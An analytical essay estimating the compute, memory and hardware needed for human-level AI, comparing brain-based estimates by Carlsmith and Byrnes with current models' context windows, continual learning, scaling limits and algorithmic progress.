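At 1,000 racks a month, Nvidia would need almost three years to make the chips for the second kind of emulation and nearly 3,000 years for the third. These figures matter for copying a brain without understanding it, but they are little help in estimating the hardware for an assistant, which only has to do the same work as the brain.

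### Byrnes's case for one gaming computer

Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that even Carlsmith's central figure is too high. He sets the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at inventing new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumes that people have known how to build such a system for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient.

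Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation, but uses 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they implement. A laptop, for example, does vastly more work if it multiplies two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than if it multiplies them directly. Byrnes thinks that skipping the simulation might reduce the requirement by another factor of 100, though he offers no derivation for that number. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 gaming card performs.

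For memory, he estimates that an adult brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 GB:

- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would probably fit into 100 GB with little loss.
- It holds perhaps 100 times as much knowledge of words and facts as any person, so a person's share is about 1 GB.
- That kind of knowledge takes up around a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

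As a cross-check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all 10 GB about 100 times a second.

Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one gaming computer with this card could run human-level AGI at human speed. He gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming computer from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

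If he is right, limits on large chip clusters would not contain such systems once the algorithm was public, because people already own huge numbers of suitable cards. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) extends the argument to training, which he also expects to need about one gaming card. Tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system from scratch, and he thinks knowing where every giant data centre was and what it was running would help governments only marginally.

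The conclusion depends on an algorithm that nobody has published. Until someone finds it, limits on clusters would still affect the most capable models, which run on many linked chips. These limits might also delay the discovery if researchers need those models to make it. Byrnes doubts this and expects the breakthrough to come from people experimenting with small models.

### Whether a graphics card can run a brain-like circuit

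Readers who commented on Byrnes's post mostly accepted his count of spikes but not the conclusion that one card is enough.

One objection is that the brain's circuits are sparse, while graphics cards reach their top speed when they multiply full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, and only a few neurons fire at any moment, so a grid that represents such a circuit consists mostly of zeros. According to one commenter, covering the cortex with these grids would mean representing at least 10¹⁵ possible connections and updating them 100 times a second, which requires at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

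The same commenter argued that memory bandwidth would be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A circuit that serves one user must read about one byte from memory for every FLOP, as a language model does during decoding. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that is 10¹⁴ bytes per second, or 100 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090.

Byrnes's estimate of 10 GB would remove this problem if a circuit could be as small as the information it holds, but the commenter said it could not. Compressed information usually takes more computation to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it must use all its weights to compute a single point. A large table of points takes much more space but needs only one lookup. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because a large, mostly inactive circuit saves energy and computation.

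A computer engineer among the commenters counted one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, or 68 TB. Holding that much data in 2023 would have taken 960 of Nvidia's A100 chips and perhaps $50 million. It would now fit into the HBM of 237 Rubin chips, or just over three racks, and the chips could read all 68 TB about 65 times per second. Even this pessimistic estimate is small for a data centre, though far beyond a home computer.

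Byrnes replied that a program doesn't need a virtual neuron for every real one. If the brain represents an idea as a random set of active neurons, a program can give the idea a serial number instead. A group of about 100 neurons may also work as a unit whose function can be written in only a few lines of code.

He also doubts that the brain's many synapses save computation, because GPT-3 seems to do a comparable amount of thinking with less computation. He assumes that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of a brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He treats one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 as roughly equivalent to a thought and estimates that they take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. But GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight and the backward pass 4, so the total is about 10¹² FLOP. That is a third as much as the brain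 uses, a difference well within the uncertainty of the other numbers.

Current models provide some support for each side. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion main weights to produce a token, so it too is a large circuit that is mostly inactive. At 4.5 bits per weight, the whole network takes about 310 GB, which would fill 13 RTX 4090s with 24 GB each, but producing a token requires reading only about 9 GB of weights. One card's memory bandwidth would be enough for about 110 tokens per second, so memory capacity would be the main obstacle. However, the model stores far more facts than any person knows, and Byrnes's system could do without most of them.

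### How much a brain remembers

Estimates of the brain's memory capacity differ by a factor of thousands, depending on whether they are based on synapses or on how much people can remember. Carlsmith collects several figures for the information in one synapse. The totals below assume 10¹⁴ synapses and would be ten times as large with 10¹⁵.

| Estimate | Bits per synapse | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure cited by Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.25 | 3 TB |
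| Synapses with only two strengths | 1 | 13 TB |
| Minimum from a 2015 study of synapses | 4.7 | 59 TB |

Byrnes gives two explanations for why 10 GB of knowledge might occupy so many synapses. A synapse both stores information and does calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Several synapses may also have to act together to make one working connection.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his upper bound to about 100 GB, after a commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, pointed to Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, including telephone directories. At a megabyte each, the books alone come to 9 GB. Byrnes kept his probabilities, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size. The change could still matter a lot, since 100 GB is four times what an RTX 4090 can hold. One card would not be enough for a system that had to consult all 100 GB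 for every thought. Byrnes thinks most memories lie dormant at any moment, which would explain why people often need a reminder before they recall something.

He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a great many possible patterns, most of them false, until the evidence favours a few and it can discard the rest. This suggests that an assistant that keeps learning from its user needs more memory, possibly much more, than one that only applies what it already knows. Byrnes considers learning during use essential for AGI, but guesses that this extra tracking matters in less than 1% of the brain's activity.

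The brain figures suggest that an assistant with a year of memory doesn't need a complete record. At Byrnes's rate of 100 bits per second, which he thinks may be too high, a person forms 90 MB of lasting memory in 2,000 working hours. The year of screenshots in the earlier estimate took 3.2 TB in V4.1-Flash's cache, about 35,000 times as much. But people forget nearly everything, including details that turn out to matter, so an assistant might be more useful if it forgot less.

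### Brains and running models in FLOP/s

To write 50 tokens per second with its 16 billion active parameters, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs:

2 × 16 billion × 50 = 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is about 600 times below 10¹⁵, and below even the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. This does not mean the model needs 600 times as much compute to match a person, partly because the gap depends on how fast the model generates tokens. Fifty tokens per second is far faster than anyone thinks in words. At Epoch AI's figure of 125 words per minute, or about 3 tokens per second, the same model would be about 10,000 times below 10¹⁵.

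The ratio also changes completely with the task. These figures for V4.1-Flash follow from the earlier estimates for images and a year of memory:

| Task | FLOP/s | Compared with 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 50 tokens per second | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1/600 |
| Watching a screen at two small images per second, without searching older ones | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1/80 |
| Watching 30 full-size images per second, without searching older ones | 10¹⁵ | about equal |
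| Watching a screen while searching a full year of images for every new token | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 22 times as much |

A person can watch, remember and talk at the same time, and Carlsmith's central estimate for all of this is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. V4.1-Flash needs very little computation to write, but a great deal to watch smooth video or search a long history, because it processes every frame from scratch and compares each new token with the whole record. The brain is evidence that these tasks can be done with less computation, but engineers don't yet know how. Until they do, the computation a real assistant needs will depend on the algorithms they have.

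Chips capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s have been on sale since 2022, but nobody has yet made one do everything a person can. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, something other than arithmetic speed is missing, such as memory, training or a better algorithm. He warned in 2020 that creating the software could be extremely difficult even with sufficient hardware.

Byrnes believes that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never run ambitious projects without human help. He argues that the human cortex enables people to invent new science and run large companies, so a learning algorithm that can do these things must exist, even though nobody knows how the cortex works. His argument doesn't rule out language models gaining the same abilities in a different way. If they do, measurements of the models will be a much better guide to hardware needs than any count of synapses.

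## What the requirements imply for AI in the next few years

Forecasters disagree about what these constraints imply. Epoch AI thinks much longer contexts could soon let models learn on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers on-the-job learning a separate problem that larger models won't solve by themselves. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on quantization, expects progress to stop because of the time and energy needed to move data. All three arguments date from 2025, so events in 2026 offer a first test.

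### Longer contexts as a way to learn

Epoch AI's argument rests on four premises:

- A model can learn from its context, for example by correcting a mistake and not repeating it.
- Context windows can grow until they hold months of work.
- Reinforcement learning can teach models to use that much context well.
- Better chips and algorithms will make it affordable.

If all four hold, a model could keep gaining knowledge after deployment without changes to its weights. One objection is that summaries lose the knowledge people can't put into words. Epoch AI replies that a much longer context window needs less summarising, and that a trained cache could hold some of the knowledge that text can't.

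The premise about cost looks good for text, since a year of reading and thinking would fit in 32 GB of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache. The premise about growth in context windows looks much weaker. Epoch AI started with 123 models, the latest from June 2025, and kept those whose windows were among the ten longest at release. It then fitted a trend to them and found 30-fold growth per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. The first ten models in the data qualify automatically, including a GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 4,000 tokens. This lowers the trend's starting point and makes growth look faster.

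The longest window available at each date gives a different picture:

| Date | Model | Context window | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | – |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 31-fold |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 6-fold |
| October 2026 | Fern 0.1 | 10 million | none |

If the longest context window had kept growing 30-fold a year after Llama 4 Scout, it would now be about 2.9 billion tokens. Even at 10-fold a year, it would be 460 million. The data don't include the 100-million-token window Magic announced in 2024, and adding it would only move the peak earlier.

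The leading developers' context windows have stayed the same size or shrunk. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about twice as many tokens in 2024 as Gemini 4 does now, and GPT-4.1 already accepted a million in April 2025. *The million token models* calls the million-token window a commodity and argues that the leading models now differ in recall, delay and price.

Usable context has grown much more than context windows have. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80% on two tests, one of story comprehension and one of finding the right passage among similar ones. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, and about 877,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a 1-million-token window. The best result rose more than 250-fold in nine months. These estimates are rough, partly because the story test stops at 192,000 tokens. In a version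 of the passage test with eight similar passages instead of two, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

A year of text is 36 times as long as the context windows of the leading models. Growth at the old rate would close that gap in little more than a year. A year of screenshots is 3.6 billion tokens, which is far too many to handle by enlarging the window.

### Training on tasks that last for weeks

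Epoch AI also expects long contexts to improve reinforcement learning. Some valuable tasks, such as choosing a research direction, give no clear result for months, and a model may succeed only rarely. If 1% of attempts succeed, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. At 10 million tokens each, those attempts would use a billion tokens and produce perhaps one useful example. Long contexts also help models check long answers and generate new practice tasks.

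Developers can buy more tokens more easily than they can speed up a single long run. At 100 tokens per second, a model needs 28 hours to write 10 million tokens and 116 days to write a billion. Developers can run many attempts at once, but they have to wait for an attempt to finish before they know whether a new training method worked. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by Epoch AI, said this is probably "the strongest case for long timelines". Memory bandwidth therefore affects the speed of AI research as well as how long a user waits for an answer.

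### Continual learning as a separate obstacle

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get better with practice. A model starts every session with the same abilities. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. On this view, a larger model starts with more ability but still doesn't improve on the job. Patel forecast 2032 for AI that learns office work on the job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years.

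Test scores from that time support him. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides human cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall but zero on one of the ten, long-term memory storage (the ability to keep learning new information). GPT-5 still scored zero on all three parts of the long-term memory test, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Two years of larger and better models had improved other abilities, including working memory, which rose from 25 to 43.8 points out of 100.

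The effect of a zero score depends on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that with equal weights a system could keep nothing between sessions and lose only 10 points. The coherence paper uses a geometric mean, so strong abilities make up for weak ones much less. For example, GPT-5's four working-memory scores were 100, 0, 25 and 50, which have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9 by the paper's method.

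Reynolds also writes that models use long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence", but that may be good enough for an employer. Codex answered about 70% of the questions on a history of 115 million tokens by searching ordinary files. The results of zero also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2.

The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence against Patel's view. Claude's score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% between two models released ten weeks apart, neither of which learns from its users, so a more capable model can apparently do much more of the work without that kind of learning. But the index mostly leaves out the jobs Patel has in mind, because a freelance project comes with a brief that contains most of what the worker needs.

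Training on a workplace's own material has also become cheap. In January 2026 Dettmers and his colleagues released SERA, a method for adapting a coding model with 32 billion weights to a company's private code. It picks a random function in working code and tells a larger model that there is a bug nearby. There is usually no bug, but the larger model finds something to improve. It then writes a bug report based on its change and solves the problem again from the report. If the two solutions overlap enough, they become training examples. Dettmers reports that the adapted model matches or beats the larger model on that code after a couple of GPU-days, which would cost around $220 at Nebius' price for an H100.

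That is one round of training on existing code, and it doesn't show that a model could keep improving for months from its own mistakes. Test-time training aims at something closer to this, but so far it has worked only in models much smaller than the leading ones. Patel's obstacle seems to consist of two problems. Systems can increasingly remember facts and procedures, but there is little evidence yet that they get better with practice.

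### Memory movement and the end of GPU gains

Dettmers set out his case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025):

1. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper, but they help less with moving data, because a larger memory is necessarily farther from the arithmetic units.
2. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to cover this cost.
3. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from additions that work only once, such as HBM, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic.
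4. Improvements to whole racks will run out in 2026 or 2027, and the transformer is already close to the physical optimum.

He concluded that scaling had one year left, maybe two. His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition, which includes physical work, so a system that could do every office job would not count. He expects robots to have a limited effect because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he told listeners to use AI agents or be left behind.

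The premise about moving data agrees with the measurements of decode, in which memory bandwidth was nearly exhausted while most of the arithmetic units sat idle. The premise about GPUs is also stronger than the headline specifications suggest. A Vera Rubin rack costs about $126,000 per chip, compared with the $30,000 that Kiyawat and Skadron assume for an H100. Per dollar, Rubin offers about as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 did in 2022, 1.4 times the bandwidth and slightly less memory. At 4 bits, it offers about eight times as many operations per dollar as the H100 does at 16 bits. But models lose accuracy quickly below 4 bits, so chipmakers can hardly repeat that gain by reducing precision further. The comparison somewhat understates Rubin's value, because the rack price includes processors and networking and reflects this year's memory shortage.

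Companies have kept growing by buying more chips. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) estimates that demand for computation grows fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Two more years of fourfold growth would take that to $640 billion a year. Spending can't keep rising this fast for long, so Dettmers is probably right that one source of progress will weaken within a few years.

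He underestimated how much could still be gained by changing attention. DeepSeek-V3.2, the company's current model when he wrote, needs 48 KB of cache per token. V4.1-Flash, released nine months later, needs 0.89 KB, or 54 times less. This is a much larger saving in memory movement, which he identified as the bottleneck, than any generation of chips has delivered.

Progress also hasn't slowed as expected. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so the speed-up may be smaller for other kinds of text.

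### How much headroom existing chips have

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. According to Together AI's summary of his reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), chips often reach only about 20% of their top arithmetic speed in leading training runs, and they often reach less than 10% when running models. Fu also argued that the models of the time were built on older hardware and so did not yet reflect what the newest clusters could do.

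The figure for training allows at most a fivefold gain, equal to about 21 months of growth in chip sales at the current rate. Developers can make this gain only once, too, although 4-bit training could add to it.

Low use of arithmetic in decode means something different, because the chip is mostly waiting for memory, however good the software is. Fu's second number therefore supports Dettmers's premise about moving data. Designers can still make progress by reducing how much the chip has to read, as they have with batching, speculative decoding and sparse attention. Fu calls this software-hardware co-design, and it describes most of the large savings of 2026.

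Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI trained Astra on some of the new hardware, using 100,000 chips from Grace Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang also declared that Astra amounts to AGI, but his use of the term is very far from Dettmers's definition.

### Algorithmic progress and fixed-algorithm estimates

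Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has outweighed growth in compute in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that better methods let a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

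Reinforcement learning accounts for some of this. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capabilities index and o3 scored 149, though the two had about the same pretraining loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

An estimate that holds the algorithm fixed can therefore go out of date very quickly. If hardware improves by a factor *h* each year and algorithms by a factor *a*, the chips needed for a given task fall as follows:

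chips needed after *t* years = chips needed now / (*h* × *a*)*ᵗ*

Memory per Nvidia chip grew by a factor of about 1.4 per year between the H100 and Rubin, while the cache per token shrank by a factor of about 20 per year between Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, and V4.1-Flash. A forecaster in 2024 who allowed for better chips but assumed Llama's attention would have overestimated the memory needed for the cache by a factor of 580 by September 2026. These two models are near opposite extremes of cache size per token, and this rate can't last, because two more years of it would leave about 2 bytes per token, less than the text itself takes up.

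An estimate that assumes algorithms won't improve is best read as an upper limit on what one task requires. Total demand may still rise as algorithms improve, because developers can use the freed capacity for longer reasoning or sharper video. Better algorithms also don't reduce some requirements, such as the 200 ms gap between turns in conversation or the number of bits needed to recall arbitrary facts.

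Nor do algorithms make chips unimportant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements work well only in large training runs. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

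rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplied research labour by ten, progress would be 3.5 times as fast if compute for experiments stayed fixed and ten times as fast if compute also grew tenfold. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If growth in chips slowed as Dettmers expects, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, though it wouldn't stop.

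backslashN (2026) points out in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* that the finding also weakens attempts to control AI by monitoring large clusters. One reply cautions that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since the claim is only about "most" of them.

### A forecast from 2022

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked what it would take for AI to replace an above-average worker in many remote jobs. He left out physical jobs to avoid the problem of robotics. The first of the four obstacles he listed was long-term context, at a time when GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens.

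| Obstacle in 2022 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keeping long-term context without an enormous model | Windows are about 500 times as long, and a million tokens can take less than 1 GB |
| Training large models more cheaply | Most Claude models of 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Running out of training data | Developers generate practice tasks and synthetic examples |
| Long interactions going "off the rails" | Claude Fable 5.1 passes every checkpoint in 41.7% of long desktop tasks |

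Barak expected a hundredfold longer context to require 10,000 times the resources, but noted that new designs might avoid this, and they did. He mentioned the diarist Claude Fredericks, who wrote about 65,000 pages. At 500 words per page, that is about 43 million tokens, which would take 39 GB in V4.1-Flash's cache. Storing a memory of that size is no longer a problem, but it is still hard to get a model to use it reliably.

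Barak was too pessimistic about the cost of training. He estimated that a model with 10 trillion weights would cost $50 billion and thought this size might be the minimum. At the speed of Photon-1's training run and the late-November rental price of an H200, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $470 million. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many weights its models have, but training them evidently didn't require a budget close to $50 billion.

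The last obstacle, the accumulation of errors over many steps, has proved the hardest to overcome. Barak pointed out that a model with a 5% error rate per step is likely to go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. Only 36% of 20-step conversations would be free of errors. Models now make far fewer errors per step, but people also give them tasks with hundreds of steps.

### How many copies can run at once

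Barak also warned against assuming that anyone can clone an AI system without limit. Copies of a model can share its weights, but each needs its own state:

copies = (usable memory − shared weights) / state per copy

This estimate assumes that the 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained Astra each have 192 GB of memory, like a B200, and run a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's design. It also assumes that each rack of 72 chips holds one set of weights. With a tenth of the memory set aside, a rack has 12.4 TB available. The weights take 0.9 TB, which leaves about 11.5 TB for the copies.

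| State of each copy | Size | Copies per rack | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens | 4.9 GB | 2,350 | 3.3 million |
| A million tokens and 1 GB of personal weights | 5.9 GB | 1,950 | 2.7 million |
| A year of text (36 million tokens) | 176 GB | 65 | 90,000 |
| A million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B's cache | 516 GB | 22 | 31,000 |
| A million tokens and a full set of personal weights | 905 GB | 13 | 18,000 |

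V4-Pro accepts only a million tokens, so the row for a year of text measures only the space that text would take up. A B200 can read its whole memory in 24 ms, so every copy could still produce about 40 tokens per second, and bandwidth is not the main limit. Copies waiting for a person can move to cheaper memory, so the number of users could be much larger than the number of copies.

How a system stores memories affects how many people could use it. If continual learning required a full set of weights for each assistant, the same chips could run only about 1/180 as many assistants as they could if a million tokens of context were enough. Small personal additions to shared weights would need little hardware by comparison.

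### Jobs that need persistent state

Many jobs need no memory between sessions because the request contains everything that matters. Examples include translating a document, checking a contract against a list of rules and writing a program from a specification. Software is an especially good case because the code, tests and record of past changes already store most of the project's history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

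People often supply the memory that agents lack. Fu thinks agents are good enough to help write GPU kernels, the small programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs, and he calls writing them the "final boss" of programming. He compares using agents to managing interns, who need clear context, well-divided tasks and someone with judgement to check the results. Agents save time on the work itself, but without persistent memory they need a manager to explain the same background every day.

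A job needs persistent state when the important knowledge builds up over time and doesn't come with the task. An account manager has to know what the company promised a client in the spring and which of the client's complaints are serious. Notes and search may well cover most of this. A research director is a harder case, because the results of a decision can take months to arrive and the lesson may only be a better sense of which ideas are worth trying.

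Care work combines nearly all the difficulties. A carer may notice that someone is walking less steadily than last week without having taken notes. To do this, an assistant would have to keep enough of the earlier video, compare it with the new video unprompted, and react before the person fell.
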